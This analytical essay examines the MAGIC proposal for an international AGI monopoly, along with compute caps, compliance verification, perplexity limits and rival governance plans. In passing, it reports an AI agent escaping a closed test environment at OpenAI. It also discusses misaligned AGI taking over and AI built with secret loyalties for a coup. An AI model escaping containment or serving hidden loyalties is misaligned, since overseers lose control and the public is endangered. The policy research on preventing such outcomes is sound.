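# The MAGIC proposal for a single international AGI developer: criticisms, rival plans and Claire Dennis's later work

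## What does the MAGIC proposal say, and where did it come from?

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is a proposed international organisation that would hold a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Member states would found MAGIC by treaty, forbid everyone else to train AI models above a certain size, and share the benefits of its research. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in October 2023, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, as a way to reduce existential risk, chiefly the risk that humanity loses control of advanced AI and does not survive. Few critics have since addressed MAGIC by name, and most of the objections that apply to it are to international or centralised AGI projects in general.

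### Authors and background

Hausenloy was then a pupil at UWCSEA East, a school in Singapore. He had been a visiting fellow at the United Nations University and an intern at Conjecture, an AI company in London, according to the Foresight Institute's *2024 Fellow Jason Hausenloy*. Miotti was Conjecture's head of governance and strategy, and Dennis was at Princeton University. A month earlier, in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) had considered what the United Nations could do about the large general-purpose models that many AI applications run on.

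Their proposal responded to a series of public calls for an international AI body, most of them modelled on one of two organisations. An "IAEA for AI" would inspect AI developers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. A "CERN for AI" would do its own research, like the European particle physics laboratory. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA". They also suggested that major governments could set up a project for existing efforts to join. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took both ideas to Washington, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. In July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed calls for a new UN body in his *Remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023)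 and listed the IAEA among its possible models.

MAGIC's closest precursor is the "Island" model described by Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. Under this model, research on the most powerful systems would move out of private companies and into a highly secure facility. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) urged Britain to lead a "CERN for AI" on these lines, and thanked Hausenloy for comments. The MAGIC paper followed three months later and added a call for an immediate ban on all advanced AI development outside MAGIC. The paper says this goes further than other proposals for international AI research institutions.

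### The case for acting before training

Many governance plans of 2023 relied on evaluations, which test an existing model for dangerous abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this was too late, because an AI system may improve rapidly during training and could become dangerous before anyone tests it. They added that the world can regulate biological weapons without first engineering one.

Conjecture had made the same case in more detail. Testers prompt a model in many ways and see what it does, so they can miss abilities that their prompts don't draw out. And if failing a test only stops a model's release, the developer still has the trained model, which someone could steal, leak, use inside the company or deploy in another country.

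These are good reasons to control training but weaker reasons for a monopoly. Conjecture also described a national regulator that would register large training runs in advance, test models at intermediate stages and order a halt, while private companies still did the training. Hausenloy and colleagues move rather quickly from the need for constant oversight to the need for a single developer. They come closest to supplying the missing argument when they say that more computing power and a direct internet connection make a system more attractive to customers, so unsafe systems will tend to win in a market.

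### Exclusivity and the compute cap

The ban on other developers requires a measure of which AI models count as advanced. Hausenloy and colleagues use compute, the computing power that goes into training a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds.

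The MAGIC proposal suggests a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation that may go into one model, of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so a thousand of them would reach the cap in about a month.

This limit was strict even then. *Taking control*, a companion paper by Miotti and Wasil (2023), recommends the same number and describes it as "around the size of ChatGPT". Governments have since set much higher thresholds. As Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the United States used 10^26 in its AI Diffusion Framework. They expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. MAGIC's cap is a tenth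 of that threshold, and it would ban models above the cap instead of placing extra requirements on them.

Below the ban, training runs that reach a "Frontier Threshold" would be subject to reporting duties, closer monitoring and regular audits by the country where they take place. Runs that reach a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. Both names appear in Conjecture's July recommendations. Hausenloy and colleagues set the ban at 10^24, so that figure is in effect the Horizon Threshold. They give no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

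Enforcement would start with cloud providers, whose data centres almost all AI developers rent. Each member state would order the providers on its territory to block any training run above the cap, and the members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons.

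In the longer term, members would have to control the chips themselves. In 2023 most commercial buyers could purchase H100s, and nobody tracked where the chips went. Few buyers could assemble enough to matter. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher quoted in the paper, guessed that fewer than 100 could, and probably about 30. But chips were becoming cheaper and more powerful, and large sums were going into AI. Members would therefore keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs or the manufacturing equipment to any country that stayed outside MAGIC or broke its rules. The three authors expressly set aside political feasibility, which includes whether states would agree to any of this.

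Compute has advantages as a target for regulation because it is physical, easy to detect and necessary for every kind of AI model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends its use on similar grounds, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. MAGIC would base an outright prohibition on the same proxy. The main difficulty, which Hausenloy and colleagues recognise, is algorithmic progress, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. They propose lowering the cap over time, but concede that the threshold may stop working altogether if advanced models become small and cheap enough.

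### The work inside MAGIC

MAGIC's mandate would be to build AI as safely as possible, even if that took much longer. Today's leading models are "black boxes" whose internal computations their developers do not understand, and some abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used a model. MAGIC would look for other designs whose limits researchers could establish in advance.

MAGIC would begin by experimenting on the largest existing models, which in 2023 were roughly at the level of GPT-4. It would then try to build a provably safe model that matched existing capabilities. If it succeeded, it would slowly make its models more capable. If its researchers could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

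Much depends on the word "provably", but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what would count as a proof. They mention two candidate designs. Cognitive Emulation, which Conjecture itself was pursuing, tries to build predictably limited systems by imitating human ways of thinking. The Open Agency model keeps a system's picture of the world separate from the parts that plan and act. They admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs, and that none of these could compete with a black-box model given more compute. The ban therefore has to come first in their scheme, because a slower and safer design has a chance only if nobody is free to overtake it.

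If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the same capability from a smaller black-box model, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

That is partly why the proposal calls for heavy security. Sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks and would run on specialised encrypted hardware. Guards, cameras and biometric checks would protect the site. Scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and they would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign secrecy agreements, face prison for breaking them, and be barred from similar AI work elsewhere after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States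 and China. They accept that so much secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research, and offer a looser, somewhat less secure version with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

### Members and benefits

Any country could join. Powerful states such as the United States and China might champion the project with an initial coalition, but they would have to promise early and credibly that membership was open to all. The attraction for most countries would be a say in a technology that a few American companies currently control, and a share of the results.

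The first results would probably be scientific. MAGIC could begin with narrow systems, built for one kind of task, and use them to look for new medicines or to extend the work of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Starting with narrow systems is somewhat inconsistent with the plan to start from GPT-4-level general models, though MAGIC could do both at once. Scientific results would be easy to share, so every member could have them once MAGIC had checked that they were safe to release. Safe general-purpose systems would come later and could automate a large part of economic work, and members would then have to divide very large gains. Hausenloy and colleagues call for an equitable division but give no formula, and they describe no governing board or voting rule that could settle one.

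The proposal calls for open membership and broad participation in the ban, but would limit who can work on the most advanced research in order to protect it. Candidates for that work would be assessed on expertise, conflicts of interest, security and national balance. Many members would therefore give up the right to develop advanced AI and depend on an institution whose research they could not see.

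### The claimed precedents

For the ban, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For secrecy, they cite the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and remained secret from 1942 to 1946. For sharing benefits, they cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which they credit with giving developing countries access to medicines.

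Each comparison is looser than it first appears. Under the Montreal Protocol, industry could switch to substitute chemicals, but MAGIC would have to invent its safe substitute after the ban took effect. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the public, but Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb. TRIPS mainly requires countries to protect patents, and developing countries had to fight for the exceptions that let them make or import cheaper drugs. CERN, cited for its concentration of equipment, is the only multinational laboratory among the main examples, and it has never had a legal monopoly on particle physics.

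### Bolder versions

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis present MAGIC as "one possible scenario", compatible with other bodies such as a scientific observatory or an inspectorate. Miotti is less tentative in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, an article for TIME magazine. He calls the body the "Multilateral" AGI Consortium and tells readers that "we must" place advanced AI development in the hands of a new global institution. He compares private AGI projects to private nuclear weapons, and a compute limit to the international controls on uranium. He also cites CERN as proof that MAGIC can succeed. The paper imagined the United States and China as champions of MAGIC, but in the TIME article he proposes that the United States and Britain launch it after the British government's AI summit of November 2023.

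*Taking control*, which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil of the campaign group Control AI, turns the scenario into a recommendation for that summit. It proposes MAGIC alongside a global compute cap and a rule that companies must show a powerful system to be safe before they develop it. This rule is stricter than the monitoring and audits that the original paper proposed for development below the ban. Miotti and Wasil also give MAGIC wider powers. Member states do most of the enforcing in the original paper, but here MAGIC enforces the cap, certifies the regulators who oversee companies working below the cap, and maintains a "kill switch" that governments could use to halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use. Regulators would practise using the switch in regular drills.

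Under the proposed timetable, one leading country would impose a national cap and draft a treaty, a second summit would receive the text after six months, and most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year. Neither Hausenloy nor Dennis put their name to *Taking control* or the TIME article, so these stronger claims aren't evidence of Dennis's position.

Britain instead used the summit to launch an AI Safety Institute. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to prepare to test new models before release. This was close to the approach the MAGIC paper had rejected as insufficient. Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, was still campaigning two years later. In *The AI Ban We Need*, Miotti (2025) called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task) and again cited the recovery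 of the ozone layer as the example to follow.

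## Would the major powers join, and could anyone check compliance?

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left political feasibility out of their paper, but they sketched a route to a treaty. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, would first ban large training runs at home. These bans would form the basis of a treaty creating MAGIC.

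The most direct objection to MAGIC is that it adds another design for an international AI body, when several already existed by late 2023, without addressing the harder problem of persuading states and companies to accept one.

A country that moved first would also risk losing its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. On their figures, a country that imposed a national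 ban would have only a few months to bring in its main rival, compared with the year allowed by the timetable in *Taking control*.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply that safety, influence and a share of the benefits would give states strong reasons to join even if they never saw MAGIC's internal research. This is a good argument for countries with no leading AI developer, because they would give up very little. It is much weaker for the United States and China, which already have the influence and expect to have the benefits. Their reason to join would be almost entirely safety, so it would depend on how dangerous their leaders believe advanced AI to be.

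### A global project as a condition

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO states and China have already agreed on a compute cap, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. One possible condition is the creation of a global AI development project, with everyone outside it still bound by the original cap. Finke does not discuss MAGIC by name, but this arrangement is close to MAGIC's exclusivity.

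Finke grades each candidate on four criteria, which he ranks from most to least important as accuracy (how well it shows that the risks have been dealt with), preserving sovereignty, verifiability and having a precedent. The global project gets "medium" for accuracy, "high" for verifiability and "low" for the other two. The high grade means less for MAGIC than it might seem to, because it covers only whether states could tell that the project existed, which is easy. It would be much harder for them to tell that nobody was breaking the project's monopoly.

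The grade for sovereignty is low because a successful project might be powerful compared with any single member, and Finke thinks few governments would want to create a body like that. He adds that a state named in the agreement as a required member of the project could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. In MAGIC's case, a holdout could stop the consortium from starting. Without the United States or China there would be no monopoly, so either could demand special terms.

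Finke himself recommends a five-year agreement without the global project, during which a new organisation would work out when the cap could safely rise. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss withdrawal. A state that had closed its own advanced AI projects and then left MAGIC would restart from well behind, which would discourage members from leaving but also make governments more reluctant to sign the treaty.

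### Positions in late 2026

AI companies have become much more willing to talk about slowing down. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in 2026 but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers in September to slow down together. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

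OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

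OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind reckless ones, which is also one of the main reasons for a monopoly. But this does not amount to support for MAGIC, because the companies would keep building their own models under shared rules and MAGIC would take that work away from them.

Governments have done less. The Trump administration has been setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, but this is national supervision of private companies. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development, though they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Finke is more hopeful about shared beliefs, since leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction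 from AI alongside nuclear war. Most of these signatories, however, are scientists or executives who cannot commit their governments.

### How members would check the ban

If the major powers did sign, each would want evidence that the others were not training large models in secret. Inspectors would be looking for, for example, a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, it would reach MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

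Scher and colleagues put the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format, so the estimate assumes that developers get about 40% of the peak. That is reasonable but may now be too low. They also estimate that 16 H100s could complete 10^22 FLOP in around a week, which implies about 10^15 operations per second for each chip. This is slightly above the 16-bit peak, so it makes sense only if the developer uses a less precise 8-bit format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast. At 10^15 operations per second each, 1,000 chips would reach the cap in 11 or 12 days.

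Hausenloy and colleagues would start with cloud providers' records. These might satisfy a provider's own government, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them, particularly if it suspected that government of running a secret project. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", a way to make such records more credible. A data centre's operator logs what its chips do, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal training run.

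At the slower speed, a training run at the cap takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete in seven hours. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the data centre's working time over a year.

Records also cover only the data centres that inspectors know about, so members would have to track the chips as well. New chips are fairly easy to track because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips already in use and install cameras to check that none are removed. Future chips could report their location, which servers around the world would check by timing the chips' responses. This check would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it to fake the responses.

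Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Power consumption alone is a poor guide. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and very slow external ones. It could still run an existing model and send out text, but it could not efficiently exchange the large volumes of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups.

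Most of these mechanisms need years of research before anyone can use them. Scher and Thiergart remain fairly optimistic because physical access can often take the place of missing technology. But governments that want an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

Under MAGIC, inspectors would not have to judge whether a large training run was safe, because every large run outside MAGIC would be illegal. They would still have to tell training apart from the ordinary use of existing models, which would continue in data centres everywhere.

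### Algorithmic progress and a falling cap

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve, but all these calculations assume it stays fixed. If algorithmic progress cuts the requirement threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A model that once took 10^24 FLOP would then take about 3.7 × 10^22.

Scher and colleagues use this threefold rate, which comes from historical trends. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The difference is enormous once it compounds:

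| Yearly algorithmic progress | Compute needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 26 hours | 67 days |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 12 seconds | 12 minutes |

A sixtyfold rate seems unlikely to last for three years. But threefold is the bottom of Barnett's range, and a single discovery can match around two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

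Algorithmic progress may also have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On OpenAI's test, it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs and better data also reduce loss, so this change doesn't directly measure algorithmic progress. The test text is also OpenAI's own code, which may not represent other abilities. Still, the figures are a reason not to plan around the older rate.

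Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap as methods improved, which might work for a few years. Their cap is now three years old. At the threefold rate, it would have to be about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP today to stop the models it was meant to stop in 2023. A month-long run of that size needs only 37 H100s, which cost a little over a million dollars at 2025 prices. The proposal originally relied on very few organisations being able to assemble enough chips to exceed the cap, and each reduction makes that less true.

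Eventually the cap would fall low enough to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the cap also does nothing about models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download and modify many of them. So lowering the cap, as the MAGIC paper suggests, would gain time, perhaps a useful amount, but it could not support a permanent monopoly unless something also slowed algorithmic progress.

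### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's proposal is the most developed reply to this problem, although it addresses compute caps in general and would not create MAGIC. Its draft agreement keeps the same cap of 10^24 FLOP. That cap was less strict than it had been in 2023, because two years of better methods had made models trained within it more capable, but it was still slightly below the compute used for leading models such as DeepSeek-V3.

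Developers would need approval for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would have to hand over their training code, give supervised access to their data, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and both would have to agree in writing before training began. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

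Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be moved within 120 days to a declared site where inspectors could monitor it. Governments would update their registers of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The limit of 16 chips would become less effective over time. A group that small would need about five years to reach the cap at the slower speed, but after three years of threefold annual progress it could train an equally capable model in 67 days. Sixty-three such groups contain about a thousand chips, and they could do the same work in little more than a day if a developer found a way to link them over the internet. The draft prohibits linking them, but inspectors would have to detect violations.

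Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments restrict research as well as training, banning work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps developers evade monitoring. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to follow through interviews and whistleblower programmes. MAGIC has no comparable control over research that needs little compute. A research ban would be much more intrusive than a ban on large training runs and harder to verify, because a researcher can work on an algorithm without leaving a trace in a data centre. But without some such ban, the cap would become less and less effective.

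The draft is also more realistic about power. An executive council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members, and each could veto any decision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers agreed to it. Giving the two countries this much control might make the agreement acceptable to them, but a similar concession in MAGIC might undermine its promise of influence and an equitable share of the benefits for other members.

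Taiwan also complicates either scheme, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

### States that refuse inspection

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He too writes about compute limits in general, not about MAGIC. One danger is that the major powers refuse inspections. A military data centre may contain AI chips alongside other secrets, so a government might keep inspectors out even if it was obeying the rules, and its rivals could not tell whether it was. A state that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.

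Barnett's main reason for hope is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The treaties show that hostile powers can open secret sites to each other when they fear the alternative enough. But such arrangements may not last. Finke recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the most recent of these treaties, New START, which has since expired. The precedent is also limited because AI chips are much smaller and more numerous than missiles.

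Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today. In the meantime, satellite images, electricity supplies and purchase records could reveal some hidden chips without anyone entering a sensitive site. He thinks a government that refuses inspections can later change its mind, but that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, before they agree on any ban. The MAGIC paper proposes the opposite order, with the ban first and control of the hardware afterward.

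### Perplexity as an alternative measure

Because compute is a weak measure, some developers have also looked for a different one. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). A model that predicts unseen text better has a lower perplexity. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity would account for better training methods, because a model that learned more from the same compute would have a lower score.

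Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

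Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, so the disagreement is only about how to slow down. His main objection is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on perplexity would encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

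The scores are also hard to compare. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a common limit than they were. Measuring by the character would solve this, but the companies would also need a shared test, and OpenAI's current one uses private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat by training a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would score badly on normal text. They support a perplexity limit, but only as part of a wider set of rules.

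Compute still has two advantages for a treaty between rival powers. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning towards its limits, so a developer could not avoid them by moving work to that stage. Inspectors can also estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they have run, but to measure perplexity they would need access to the model, which a state with a secret project would not give them.

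## Would a single developer be safer, or too powerful and too slow?

Even if the major powers signed and inspectors could catch every illegal training run, that would not settle whether allowing MAGIC alone to exceed the compute cap would make anyone safer.

### The exemption dilemma

One objection, made against MAGIC by name, is that it should not be exempt from the compute cap. The reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If so, a system that escapes control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company, however well the building is guarded. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, states will also want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, MAGIC should not exceed it either.

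The objection is also political. People are less likely to accept a limit that a supposedly more responsible group may ignore than one with no exceptions, which they might accept even if it delayed a cure for cancer. Miotti helped draft a treaty that contains a global cap and does not mention MAGIC, so the cap evidently does not require MAGIC, and the exemption needs its own justification.

The first half of the dilemma is easier to answer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 21 times MAGIC's cap. MAGIC's staged plan starts from models of that level, so it would probably need its exemption from the cap just to match existing models. Letting everyone train models of that size could still be unsafe, even though the world has survived GPT-4. Better methods get more out of each FLOP every year, and the risks add up across developers. If 30 independent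 projects each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. These figures are only an illustration, and real failures would not be independent, but a single developer would still use up a safety margin more slowly than many would.

The second half of the objection is harder to answer. The best reply is that the danger depends on how developers build a model as well as on its size. A company that stops to investigate a problem falls behind its competitors. MAGIC would have no competitors, so it could take years over each step. Its plan also requires it to stop if it cannot prove a model safe, which in effect accepts the objection.

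That reply works only if safety can eventually be proved, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence for safer designs. One of their arguments is that humans are human-level systems that do not, on their own, cause human extinction. This suggests that safe human-level systems can exist, but not that anyone can build one in software. If no proof ever came, the stop rule would hold MAGIC at roughly the level of existing models, and the exemption would have produced little more than a well-protected research laboratory.

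That would be tolerable if the rule held. But members that had closed their own AI projects would be waiting for medicines and economic growth, and the MAGIC proposal names nobody outside MAGIC who would decide whether a proof was good enough. Finke argues that global projects in general have a similar problem, because they reduce risk only indirectly, by making room for safety research, and still have to decide when to restrict themselves.

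Scher and colleagues at MIRI reject a joint global project as a response to current risks, because no regulator or international body knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They would consider a globally monitored project only once there was a years-long record of solved alignment problems and a consensus on the methods. Until then, researchers would have to build that record on existing models and small new ones, which may reveal little about much more capable systems. MAGIC could study larger systems directly, but that would mean taking the risk the ban is meant to prevent.

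Uncertainty about where to set the compute cap also supports the critics. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. MIRI would allow exceptions to its own cap for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These are easier to defend than an exception for one institution, because any country can use them.

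### Who would control MAGIC?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma for AGI in general. An AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity might take over if its goals were wrong, but if its goals were right, it would serve the people who controlled it and give them more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. MAGIC's research addresses only the first danger, and success would make the second more pressing.

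Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* that if AI began to improve itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. MAGIC would be that first project by law, because all others would be illegal.

Hausenloy and colleagues say very little about how to prevent misuse of MAGIC's power. They propose no voting rule, no way to remove MAGIC's leaders and no safeguard against member states misusing its systems. Their security measures would protect MAGIC from thieves, spies and disloyal scientists, but could also make abuse by its own leaders harder to expose. The secrecy agreements would deter whistleblowers, and because former staff could not do similar work elsewhere, fewer people outside MAGIC would know enough to recognise a problem.

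The usual reply is that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the current path, a private company would build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong argument for their agreement, under which nobody builds superintelligence until better institutions exist. It is a weaker argument for MAGIC, which would eventually develop powerful general-purpose systems and would need those institutions from the start.

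### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest analysis of centralisation, though it does not discuss MAGIC. It examines what would change if a single project replaced the competing Western ones while China remained a rival. It concludes, very tentatively, that centralisation would probably be harmful, and cautions against being confident that it would be beneficial.

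The effect on racing is unclear. Western companies would no longer race one another, but they would also lose some reasons to be careful, such as the wish to look more responsible than a competitor. China might respond by centralising its own development. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract more serious attacks.

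A single project would more clearly concentrate power. With no competitors, it would have more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse access to AI. It would also work more closely with the American government. A small group inside the project would find it easier to build secret loyalties into the AI and use them in a coup. Forethought accepts that checks and balances could help, but they would depend on policy, which a powerful enough project could ignore more easily than it could get rid of competitors.

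Some of this does not apply to MAGIC. If China joined, centralisation would not provoke a Chinese race, and no single government would control the project. But the argument about competitors applies more strongly, because MAGIC would have no rival anywhere, while a Western monopoly would still have a Chinese rival to limit its power.

The answer also depends on how large the other risks are. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and doubts that this risk outweighs the risk of concentrating power. Someone who thought extinction was likely without a monopoly could accept all of Forethought's other arguments and still prefer MAGIC.

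A later paper is more favourable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option. It has in mind a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and compares this with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
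| US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; possibly a larger lead | More bureaucracy; secrets may be harder to keep |
| Regulated private companies | Monopoly more likely, so less racing; possibly better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| UN-led global project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

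The two papers make different assumptions about the alternative. The 2024 paper assumes that the American government can regulate several companies well enough to limit racing between them and protect their models. The 2026 paper assumes that the United States will probably dominate AI anyway, through private companies or a partnership with them, so sharing control with allies would spread power more widely. Both assumptions seem reasonable, and a reader could accept both papers by treating good regulation as the better option and American dominance as the more likely one.

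MAGIC is closer to the UN-led project in the table than to the coalition, because it would be open to every country and the United States and China might lead it together. This would make it more legitimate than the coalition and less likely to provoke a conflict with China, but it would be harder to set up and would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) leaves out a global project and counts only companies, national governments and a US-led alliance as realistic developers. It rates the alliance as less secure than a national project, but more legitimate if several democratic governments form it.

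Forethought also adds details missing from MAGIC. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and eight other founding members 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about the AI's goals, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these decisions but would need the support of five other founders to pass one.

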